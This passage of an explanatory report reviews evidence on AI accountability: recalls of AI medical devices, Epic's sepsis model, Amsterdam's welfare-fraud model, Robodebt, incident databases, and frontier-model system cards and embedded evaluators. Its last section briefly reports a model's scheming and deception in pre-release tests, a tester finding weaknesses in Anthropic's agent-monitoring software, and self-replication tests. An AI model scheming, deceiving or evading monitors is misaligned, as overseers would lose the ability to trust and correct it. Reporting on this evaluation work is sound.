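Two teams have tested whether devices with published clinical evidence are less likely to be recalled. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls across 60 of 950 devices. Of these recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 79 came within a year of clearance, about twice the usual rate for 510(k) devices.

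*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Companies had recalled 43 of them.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall records up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Outcome | Any recall | Time from clearance to recall |
| Devices compared | No clinical validation reported, against some reported | Summary doesn't say whether there was a study, against a study reported |
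| Other factors in the analysis | Type of company, specialty, cleared before or after 2020 | More than 30, including hardware and reports of problems |
| Result | Odds ratio 2.8 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

The odds of recall are the number of devices recalled divided by the number not recalled. An odds ratio of 2.8 means these odds were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation. Because recalls are rare, such devices were also about 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and Lee and colleagues' interval lies entirely above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for their result.

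A hazard ratio compares recall rates among devices not yet recalled. A ratio of 1.39 means that, at any given time, devices with no information about a study were being recalled at a 39% higher rate. Ren and colleagues' model gives a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.84 and 3.52, which is anywhere from a 16% lower rate to three and a half times the rate. The range includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

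Ren and colleagues nevertheless describe missing information as a significant factor. They had decided to count any result as evidence of higher risk if the model gave at least an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. This standard is much weaker than requiring the 95% interval to exclude 1. It can be reasonable for deciding which devices to watch more closely, but is too weak to establish that missing evidence predicts recalls.

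### Why the results differ

The raw numbers in the two studies are much closer than the headline results. These are Ren and colleagues' figures before any adjustment:

| What the summary states | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The maker did a clinical study | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Nobody did one | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Nothing either way | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

In the last two rows combined, 30 devices were recalled and 368 were not. Where the maker reported a study, 13 were recalled and 492 were not. The odds ratio is (30 ÷ 368) ÷ (13 ÷ 492), or about 3.1, slightly higher than the 2.8 that Lee and colleagues reported. The difference between the studies therefore seems to come mostly from the analysis.

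Hardware is probably part of the explanation. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. A scanner has parts that can overheat or break, however good its AI is. If makers of equipment are also less likely to report clinical studies, some of the apparent benefit of reporting a study arises because more of the devices with studies are software alone. Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware, but Lee and colleagues do not list it among their adjustments.

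But Ren and colleagues also adjusted for whether users or manufacturers had reported problems with the device, which they arguably should not have done. Suppose a company skips a clinical study, its software misreads scans, hospitals complain, and the company recalls it. The complaints are one of the steps by which poor testing leads to a recall, so comparing only devices with similar complaints removes some of the effect the researchers are looking for. Their statistical method also pulls weak effects towards zero. That is sensible with 43 recalls and more than 30 factors, but it could hide a modest real effect.

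The two papers also classify devices differently. Lee and colleagues put devices without validation in one category, which presumably included those whose summaries didn't mention a study. Ren and colleagues split these devices into two smaller groups, which made each estimate less precise. In their model, a typical device with no reported problems had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a study, 4.9% if it had none and 5.4% if the summary didn't say.

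Follow-up time may also matter, because a device cleared in July 2024 had hardly any time to be recalled by that August. Ren and colleagues accounted for each device's time on the market, whereas Lee and colleagues only separated devices cleared from 2020 onwards from older ones. Lee and colleagues' records also ran about three months longer and covered 47 more devices. These differences seem too small to explain the 17 additional recalled devices, so the teams probably matched recalls to devices differently.

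Lee and colleagues' estimate probably overstates the effect of clinical testing, and Ren and colleagues' may understate it. The two studies don't independently confirm each other, because both drew on the same FDA list. In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool for predicting recalls, the number of patients in a device's trials was the most influential factor, but this isn't independent confirmation either, because its developers built the tool on Lee and colleagues' dataset.

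### Testing, publishing and careful makers

Even a firm link between published evidence and fewer recalls could have three different causes. Clinical testing may lead companies to fix faults before sale. Publishing the results may pressure them to make better devices. Or careful companies may both run studies and build good products, in which case forcing a careless company to run a study might achieve little.

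Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". The timing of the recalls gives this some support, because a trial might have caught a fault that shows up in the first year of use. But the recall data don't show that more demanding tests work better. Among recalled devices, those with forward-looking trials averaged 2.0 recalls each and those tested on existing records averaged 1.9, while those with no reported validation averaged 3.4.

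The evidence that publication is a separate cause is weaker still. Testing this would require comparing devices whose makers tested them and published the results with devices whose makers tested them equally well but didn't publish. Public summaries don't show which devices belong in the second group. Ren and colleagues' raw figures offer a small clue, since devices whose summaries didn't mention a study had almost the same recall rate as devices whose summaries said there was none. The simplest explanation is that most makers who didn't mention a study hadn't done one. The FDA could check this in its confidential files.

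Differences between companies also matter. Lee and colleagues found that devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of recall, a stronger association than the one for missing validation. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Larger sales are another possible reason, because a widely used device gives users more chances to notice a fault. Comparing tested and untested devices from the same company, with similar sales, would remove much of this uncertainty.

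### What recalls miss

A recall happens only if somebody notices a fault and the company acts on it. A low recall rate can therefore mean that a device works well, that hardly anyone uses it, or that its mistakes go unrecognised as device faults. If software misses a tumour on a scan, for example, the radiologist may miss it too, and then nobody will report a malfunction. A company that watches its products closely may also recall more of them than a negligent competitor.

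The databases of reported problems don't fill this gap. Ren and colleagues searched both the FDA's reports and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled.

Companies can also correct software through routine updates without calling them recalls, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Fixing a fault quickly this way may be best for patients, but researchers can't count it. A device that worked as designed but was less accurate for women might not be recalled either. Because so few summaries report results by sex, many hospitals would have no figure to compare with their own.

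Many predictive tools are missing from these statistics because hospitals run them inside their electronic record systems, where they often fall outside the FDA's review of devices. Somebody has to test such a tool on the hospital's own patients to find out whether it works.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others published an independent test of the model on hospital patients. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients, according to figures cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues.

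Other outside tests gave very mixed results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* summarises them as areas under the curve (AUCs) from 0.47 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the model did no better than chance in at least one of these tests.

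One weakness was that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so they may learn nothing new from a score that rises afterwards. Another was that every hospital used the same formula with fixed weights, though patients and routines differ between hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a collection of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients. Epic trained it to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, which is based on suspected infection and signs of organ failure.

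*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then compared the two versions across 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Staff received alerts from version 2 while version 1 kept calculating scores in the background. Because both versions scored the same patients at the same time, changes in patients or medical practice can't explain any difference between them, as they could in many before-and-after audits.

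| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis, with the alert set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did better at every site, but it is still far too unreliable to use without other checks. At the setting in the table, it would have caught about 807 of the study's 1,345 visits with sepsis at the University of Michigan and missed 538. It would also have flagged about 5,300 visits without sepsis.

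The results are less favourable for predicting sepsis within a single nursing shift. At the same setting, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. A hospital also can't copy another's settings. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37.

On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out scores from the first hour of care when no blood count was available, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. They also counted sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so a case that doctors overlooked would not count as a miss.

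This definition might have made version 2 look more accurate than it was, because its alerts could have prompted the orders that made a patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, since recorded sepsis rates didn't change when the hospitals switched versions. They also found no major differences in results by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from each group's sepsis rate. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

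In the Epic case, outsiders showed that a product worked badly, Epic replaced it, and outsiders confirmed that the replacement was better. Most cases do not get that far. Obermeyer and colleagues' work on the biased health score, for example, lacks the last confirmation. The timing suggests that criticism influenced Epic, though the company may have planned a new model anyway.

The corrected model also reaches patients only where their hospital has switched to it. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

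### American rules on disclosure for clinical AI

Since January 2025, hospitals have had a right to information about predictive tools like Epic's, because federally certified record software must show users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers. These cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer tested it, how well it performs and who monitors it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks. More than 96% of American hospitals use certified software, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

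Both requirements end on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, removed them in a rule it published in October. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and dropped only 14, but it kept the plan to abolish these model cards. It also removed developers' duty to keep the information up to date, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The saving in that title is for the whole rule, so the cost of the model cards can't be worked out from it.

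ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal rules against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety.

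This is a good reply to the point about clinicians, since American mortgage data also had its effect through a few expert readers. ONC made a stronger argument in its proposal when it said that nobody had demonstrated the cards' clinical usefulness. There seems to be no published study of whether hospitals with access to the 31 facts chose better tools or caught more faults. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it, which left little time for such a study.

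The FDA still publishes summaries for the devices it reviews, so researchers can continue to compare the evidence with recalls. In 2023 it issued draft guidance on when a 510(k) device needs clinical data, but it had not finalised the guidance by August 2025. The FDA doesn't review many of the tools in hospital record systems, and Nonalgorithmic notes that the rule against discrimination is the only federal safeguard left for them.

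Hospitals can still require the 31 facts in their contracts and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates a model. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, and it may have statisticians who can test the tool on its own patients. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to run the test.

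## Case reports from public services and records of incidents

Welfare offices have no equivalent of the FDA's lists of devices and recalls, so researchers mostly learn about the AI these offices use one case at a time. The best-documented case is Smart Check, a program that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications. It is unusually informative because the city followed most of the practices this field recommends and then let journalists examine the results.

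### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should look into, a decision that caseworkers had made until then. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. They found no wrongdoing in more than half of their investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

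The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each input raised or lowered a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators, and a person made the final decision on the benefit.

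The city also assessed the project's impact on privacy and human rights. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved it. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. The council's comments led the developers to remove age and use fewer inputs, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

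The city went ahead despite the council's opposition. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence*, it later credited the council with "valuable input" but did not mention that the council had opposed the project. Officials may also misjudge what benefit recipients will accept. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when they were paid for accurate guesses.

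### Bias tests and reweighting

In 2022 Amsterdam ran its welfare fraud model on applications from the previous year, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. A flag was wrong if the application did not need investigation. The city wanted wrong flags to affect an equal share of each group, so for each group it divided the number of wrong flags by the total number of applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives this measure and several others for the original model.

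| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens. Among people whose applications needed no investigation, the difference was 70%. The gap is smaller on the city's measure because the number of wrong flags is divided by the number of all applicants in the group, including those who did warrant investigation, and in these data they made up a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch ones.

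A model could therefore pass the city's test and still wrongly flag a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation. About 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed none. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. The city chose its measure because needless investigations harm people, but the measure in the third row of the table seems closer to that concern. As with COMPAS, no model could have equalised every measure.

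The original model also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the inputs did not prevent this, because other inputs can be correlated with them.

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones among cases that had warranted investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. Tests on past applications then showed nearly equal shares of wrong flags for the two groups. The developers did not try to correct other biases, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

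The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before automating a decision. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the original model's bias.

### What happened in the pilot

In a mid-2023 pilot, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time the applicants it flagged could be investigated. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register places it between April and July.

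The results were poor. The model sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and the chance that a flagged application needed investigation hardly changed. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. These biases were the reverse of those in the first test and matched those of the caseworkers.

Some of the excess flags probably arose because a threshold that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the bias between groups had reversed, even though the explainable model showed which inputs produced each score.

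The bias against women could also be partly due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. If there were no real bias, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, a difference at least as large as theirs would occur about one time in thirty. The pilot was large enough to show that the city could not rely on its earlier test, but it may not have measured the new bias precisely.

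The project's staff wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social policy in the city government, cancelled the project in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Lighthouse Reports could investigate all this because the city handed over the model and its documentation. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. The journalists had to trust the city, which failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results. They still had much better access than most outside auditors get.

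The public register is less informative. Its entry for Smart Check, which the city last changed in September 2025, correctly lists the system as out of use. But it still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases, and it omits the pilot's results.

### Did the recommended practices fail?

Critics see Smart Check as evidence that these practices cannot make such a system fair. The developers removed sensitive inputs, used an explainable model, consulted experts, wrote impact assessments and corrected a measured bias, but the product was still biased and no better than the people it was meant to replace. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the idea itself was wrong because a government should not judge people by the past behaviour of others. On this view, the assessments mainly gave officials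 the confidence to proceed.

Supporters can reply that the city found the problem itself within months, after about 1,600 applications, and that an official with the power to stop the system did so. New York's transit authority, by contrast, continued with face recognition after its trial failed.

The critics are right about most of the work before the pilot, since the design work and the tests on past data did not produce a system that worked. The supporters are right about the pilot itself, which exposed this by measuring the system's performance on real applicants. Someone other than the system's builders had the authority to stop it. The case is therefore better evidence for limited trials that can really be cancelled than for impact assessments or explainable models.

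Outside pressure probably also helped. Lighthouse Reports had requested the records in January 2023, before the pilot. Groot Wassink told the council that critics would have been right to attack a decision to continue with a biased model.

Stopping the pilot returned applicants to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. It probably also spared some applicants needless investigations, since the model had flagged more people than caseworkers did without being right more often. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

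### Two systems exposed after the harm

Amsterdam was so careful because of a national scandal. The Dutch tax authority had used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and one of its inputs was whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Some had to repay years of benefits because of small paperwork errors.

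The parents and their lawyers found the fault first. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, began contesting decisions in 2014, and the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families in 2017. It became a national scandal only in 2019, after reporting by Trouw and the broadcaster RTL and persistent questions from members of parliament. The government resigned in January 2021 and offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each. An audit of the model could have caught the citizenship input much earlier, but it would not have changed the repayment rules that financially ruined wrongly suspected families.

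From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not use machine learning, compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where details were missing, it assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The averaging method makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits but reported no income, so the government sends her a debt notice even though her reports were accurate. Anyone with seasonal or casual work could receive the same notice.

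The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Schneider points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that some officials knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law. Recipients and welfare lawyers complained loudly, and a tribunal member ruled against the method in 2017.

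The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the government kept relying solely on averaged income to calculate debts until November 2019, despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. It stopped only when it was about to lose a test case in court. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts.

Compensation took much longer. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million for about 125,000 people, bringing the government's total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the payments are due before the end of the year, more than a decade after the scheme began.

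In both scandals, people had identified the problem years before the government acted. More documents might have helped the victims' lawyers, but the victims mainly lacked a way to make officials respond. Amsterdam's council of recipients couldn't make officials respond either. Luckily, the pilot gave officials their own reasons to stop.

Courts can sometimes stop a system without knowing its error rate. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ended the use of SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to find possible welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the legislation behind SyRI failed to balance fraud detection fairly against privacy. The government had kept the risk model secret, which weakened its case because the judges could not check how the system worked.

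### What a single case can establish

A good case report can show where the process broke down between learning of a fault and fixing it, because letters, court records and minutes reveal who knew about the fault and when. Large datasets rarely contain such details. One case can also disprove a general claim. Smart Check showed that a system can follow the recommended practices and still be unfair, and Robodebt showed that public criticism alone may not stop a bad system.

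A single case can't show how often any of this happens. Few journalists would write about other cities that followed the same practices and built good systems, and nobody might know about bad systems that were never tested. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

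Simple systems can also go unnoticed for a long time. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a rule-based risk profile that contributed to indirect discrimination, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025).

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that independent evaluations of working public systems are still rare. It used five years of real decisions and followed applicants through the whole recruitment process. Governments could reduce selection bias in the published evidence by choosing systems to audit at random and publishing every result, including unremarkable ones.

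### How incident databases collect their entries

Incident databases collect many cases, but they don't remove the selection problem. The two best-known are the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each works.

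| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Reports that contributors submit, mostly news articles | Groups of related articles from a news service |
| Who decides what counts | Human editors | Language models |
| Entries in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm |
| Main weakness | Depends on a small group of contributors | Often counts one event several times |

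The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day period, so a lawsuit months after an accident may appear as a new incident. The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but 123 named contributors sent in 84% of its submissions, and its contents partly reflect their interests. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found seven incidents in the database involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and warned that this might reflect the habits of a few editors.

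An event gets into a database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it as relevant. If half of the remaining events passed each of these six steps, about 1.6% of all events would appear in the database. If greater interest from journalists raised the share passing one step to 75%, the count would rise by half without any change in the amount of harm.

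Incident records are much more likely to include some harms than others. A chatbot that insults an American customer can make the news within hours, but a credit model that quietly overcharges people in certain postcodes, in a country with few English-speaking reporters, may never be recorded.

### Why more incidents need not mean less safety

Even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate, because the number of people using AI is also changing. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of American users who turn to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Their search of the OECD monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

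They then estimated how often chatbots had encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, using figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad responses rose by about 70% while the risk in each conversation fell by nearly half. A headline based on the incident count would have missed the drop in risk, and a company could have hidden the rise in bad responses by advertising only the lower rate. Both figures matter because the number of people harmed can keep growing even as safeguards improve.

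The totals are rough. OpenAI's percentages came from tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so the true number of bad responses may be much lower. Mengesha and colleagues also assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. Their model gives only a 59% probability that use rose while the risk per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. In the remaining 32%, the trend was too uncertain to classify.

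### Whether records prevent repeats

The founders of the AI Incident Database hoped that developers would learn from one another's failures, as airlines do. Richards and colleagues, who examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports, accept that the database has fallen short of this aim. There seems to be no published study showing that recording an AI failure makes a similar one less likely.

The reports usually don't contain enough technical detail for an engineer to learn from. Richards and colleagues point to one exception, a study that identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. The study was possible because official accident investigators had published their findings. Most incidents in the database never get such an investigation.

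The database's editors have tried to fill the gap by collecting responses from the companies involved. By March 2025 they had labelled 163 reports as responses, but only about 3% were official statements in which a developer or user of the system acknowledged the incident. Even in those, organisations said they intended to learn but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently. Other companies blamed someone else when responding to journalists. After outside tests of the sepsis model, for example, a spokesperson for its developer said customers could have adapted it to their own practice.

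Incidents repeat often enough that the database has a category for "variants". *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes these as events whose causes and harms resemble those of an earlier incident. Richards and colleagues counted 41 Tesla crashes in one part of the database alone. In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The story was reported around the world, yet courts have since caught hundreds of other people doing the same thing. The publicity may still have helped, because far more people now use chatbots for legal work, but we can't tell whether it did from the number of cases.

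Some evidence supports the early steps. Richards and colleagues cite a study in which the database improved machine learning students' understanding of AI harms and made the problem seem more urgent to them. This fits the hint from McNamara and colleagues' experiment that notorious cases influence developers more than principles do. Publicised failures also sometimes lead to rule changes. Detroit's police restricted their use of face recognition after three false arrests, though a successful lawsuit probably contributed more to that change than any database did.

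Self-driving cars would be a good place to test whether publicly explaining an incident helps prevent similar ones. American regulators require companies to report crashes, and some companies publish how many miles their cars have driven, so researchers can calculate crashes per mile. They could choose a type of crash that investigators had explained publicly, such as hitting a parked fire engine, and see whether its rate fell at companies that had not been involved. If it fell faster than the rates of other types of crash, the published explanation might be part of the reason.

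## Documentation and outside scrutiny of frontier models

Incident databases record harm after it happens, but developers of frontier models also look for dangerous behaviour before release and report the results in system cards. Some now let outside evaluators work inside the company. A serious incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed what both practices could and couldn't detect.

### From model cards to system cards

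OpenAI published one of the first system cards in April 2022, for its image generator DALL·E 2. The card described the model and the filters, usage rules and staged access around it, since all of these affected what people could make with it. The GPT-4 card of March 2023 was about 60 pages long. It included an outside test of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help, which an early version could not. The team that ran this test later became METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

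Since then, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models. Outsiders tested GPT-5 on long unsupervised tasks, deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. But Wan and colleagues found that only some of the 13 developers in their transparency index let third parties test a model before release.

System cards differ between companies, but the long ones from OpenAI and Anthropic usually cover these subjects:

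| Subject | What the developer reports | What a reader still can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous abilities | Whether the model could help with biological weapons, hacking or automated AI research, judged against the developer's own thresholds | Whether the tests drew out the best the model can do |
| Safeguards | How often the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to manipulate it | How often attackers succeed after release |
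| Alignment | Signs of deception, cheating or sabotage in staged situations | Whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it |
| Bias | Scores on standard sets of questions | Error rates for different groups in real use |
| Outside tests | A summary of what evaluators found | What the evaluators asked to see and did not get |

The card for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is dated 9 July 2026. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes that organisation's contribution, which compared the model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release versions on deception, sabotage and scheming. (A model schemes when it pursues a goal of its own while appearing to cooperate.)

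System cards have mostly dropped the results broken down by group that were the core of the original model card. They mainly cover whether the model could enable a serious attack or escape control. A hospital that wants to know how often a model misreads notes about patients who speak little English will have to test that itself.

Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue from the test results that a particular danger is low. Outsiders can dispute these arguments point by point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's report alone would not have shown readers that well-informed outsiders had this doubt.

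### Outside findings that led to changes

In some documented cases, outsiders found a fault in a frontier system and the developer fixed it. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. OpenAI wrote that it fixed them within one business day. Because the flaws were new and the fix came so quickly, the center's findings almost certainly prompted it.

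In early 2026 an outside tester tried to get past the software that monitors AI agents at Anthropic. The tester found several new weaknesses, none of which seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic had patched some of the weaknesses by March but doesn't say what happened to the rest, and outsiders can't check the patches.

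It is hard to tell how much outside testing changed Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research tested an early version in 2025 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic released a later version that behaved better, and published Apollo's advice in the system card. But Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so it might have made the same corrections without Apollo.

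Outside review sometimes changes a developer's report but not the model, as when METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk. METR says both the report and the review went through several revisions, which may have improved the argument. There seems to be no public case of an outside evaluator stopping a release altogether.

### What evaluators could see in late 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

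Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators would see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. The six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the terms and Anthropic's comparison of the evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Unlike those examiners, who have legal powers, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

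A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each gets access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the assessment (passage quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, and sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

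Apollo Research published its own account of the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
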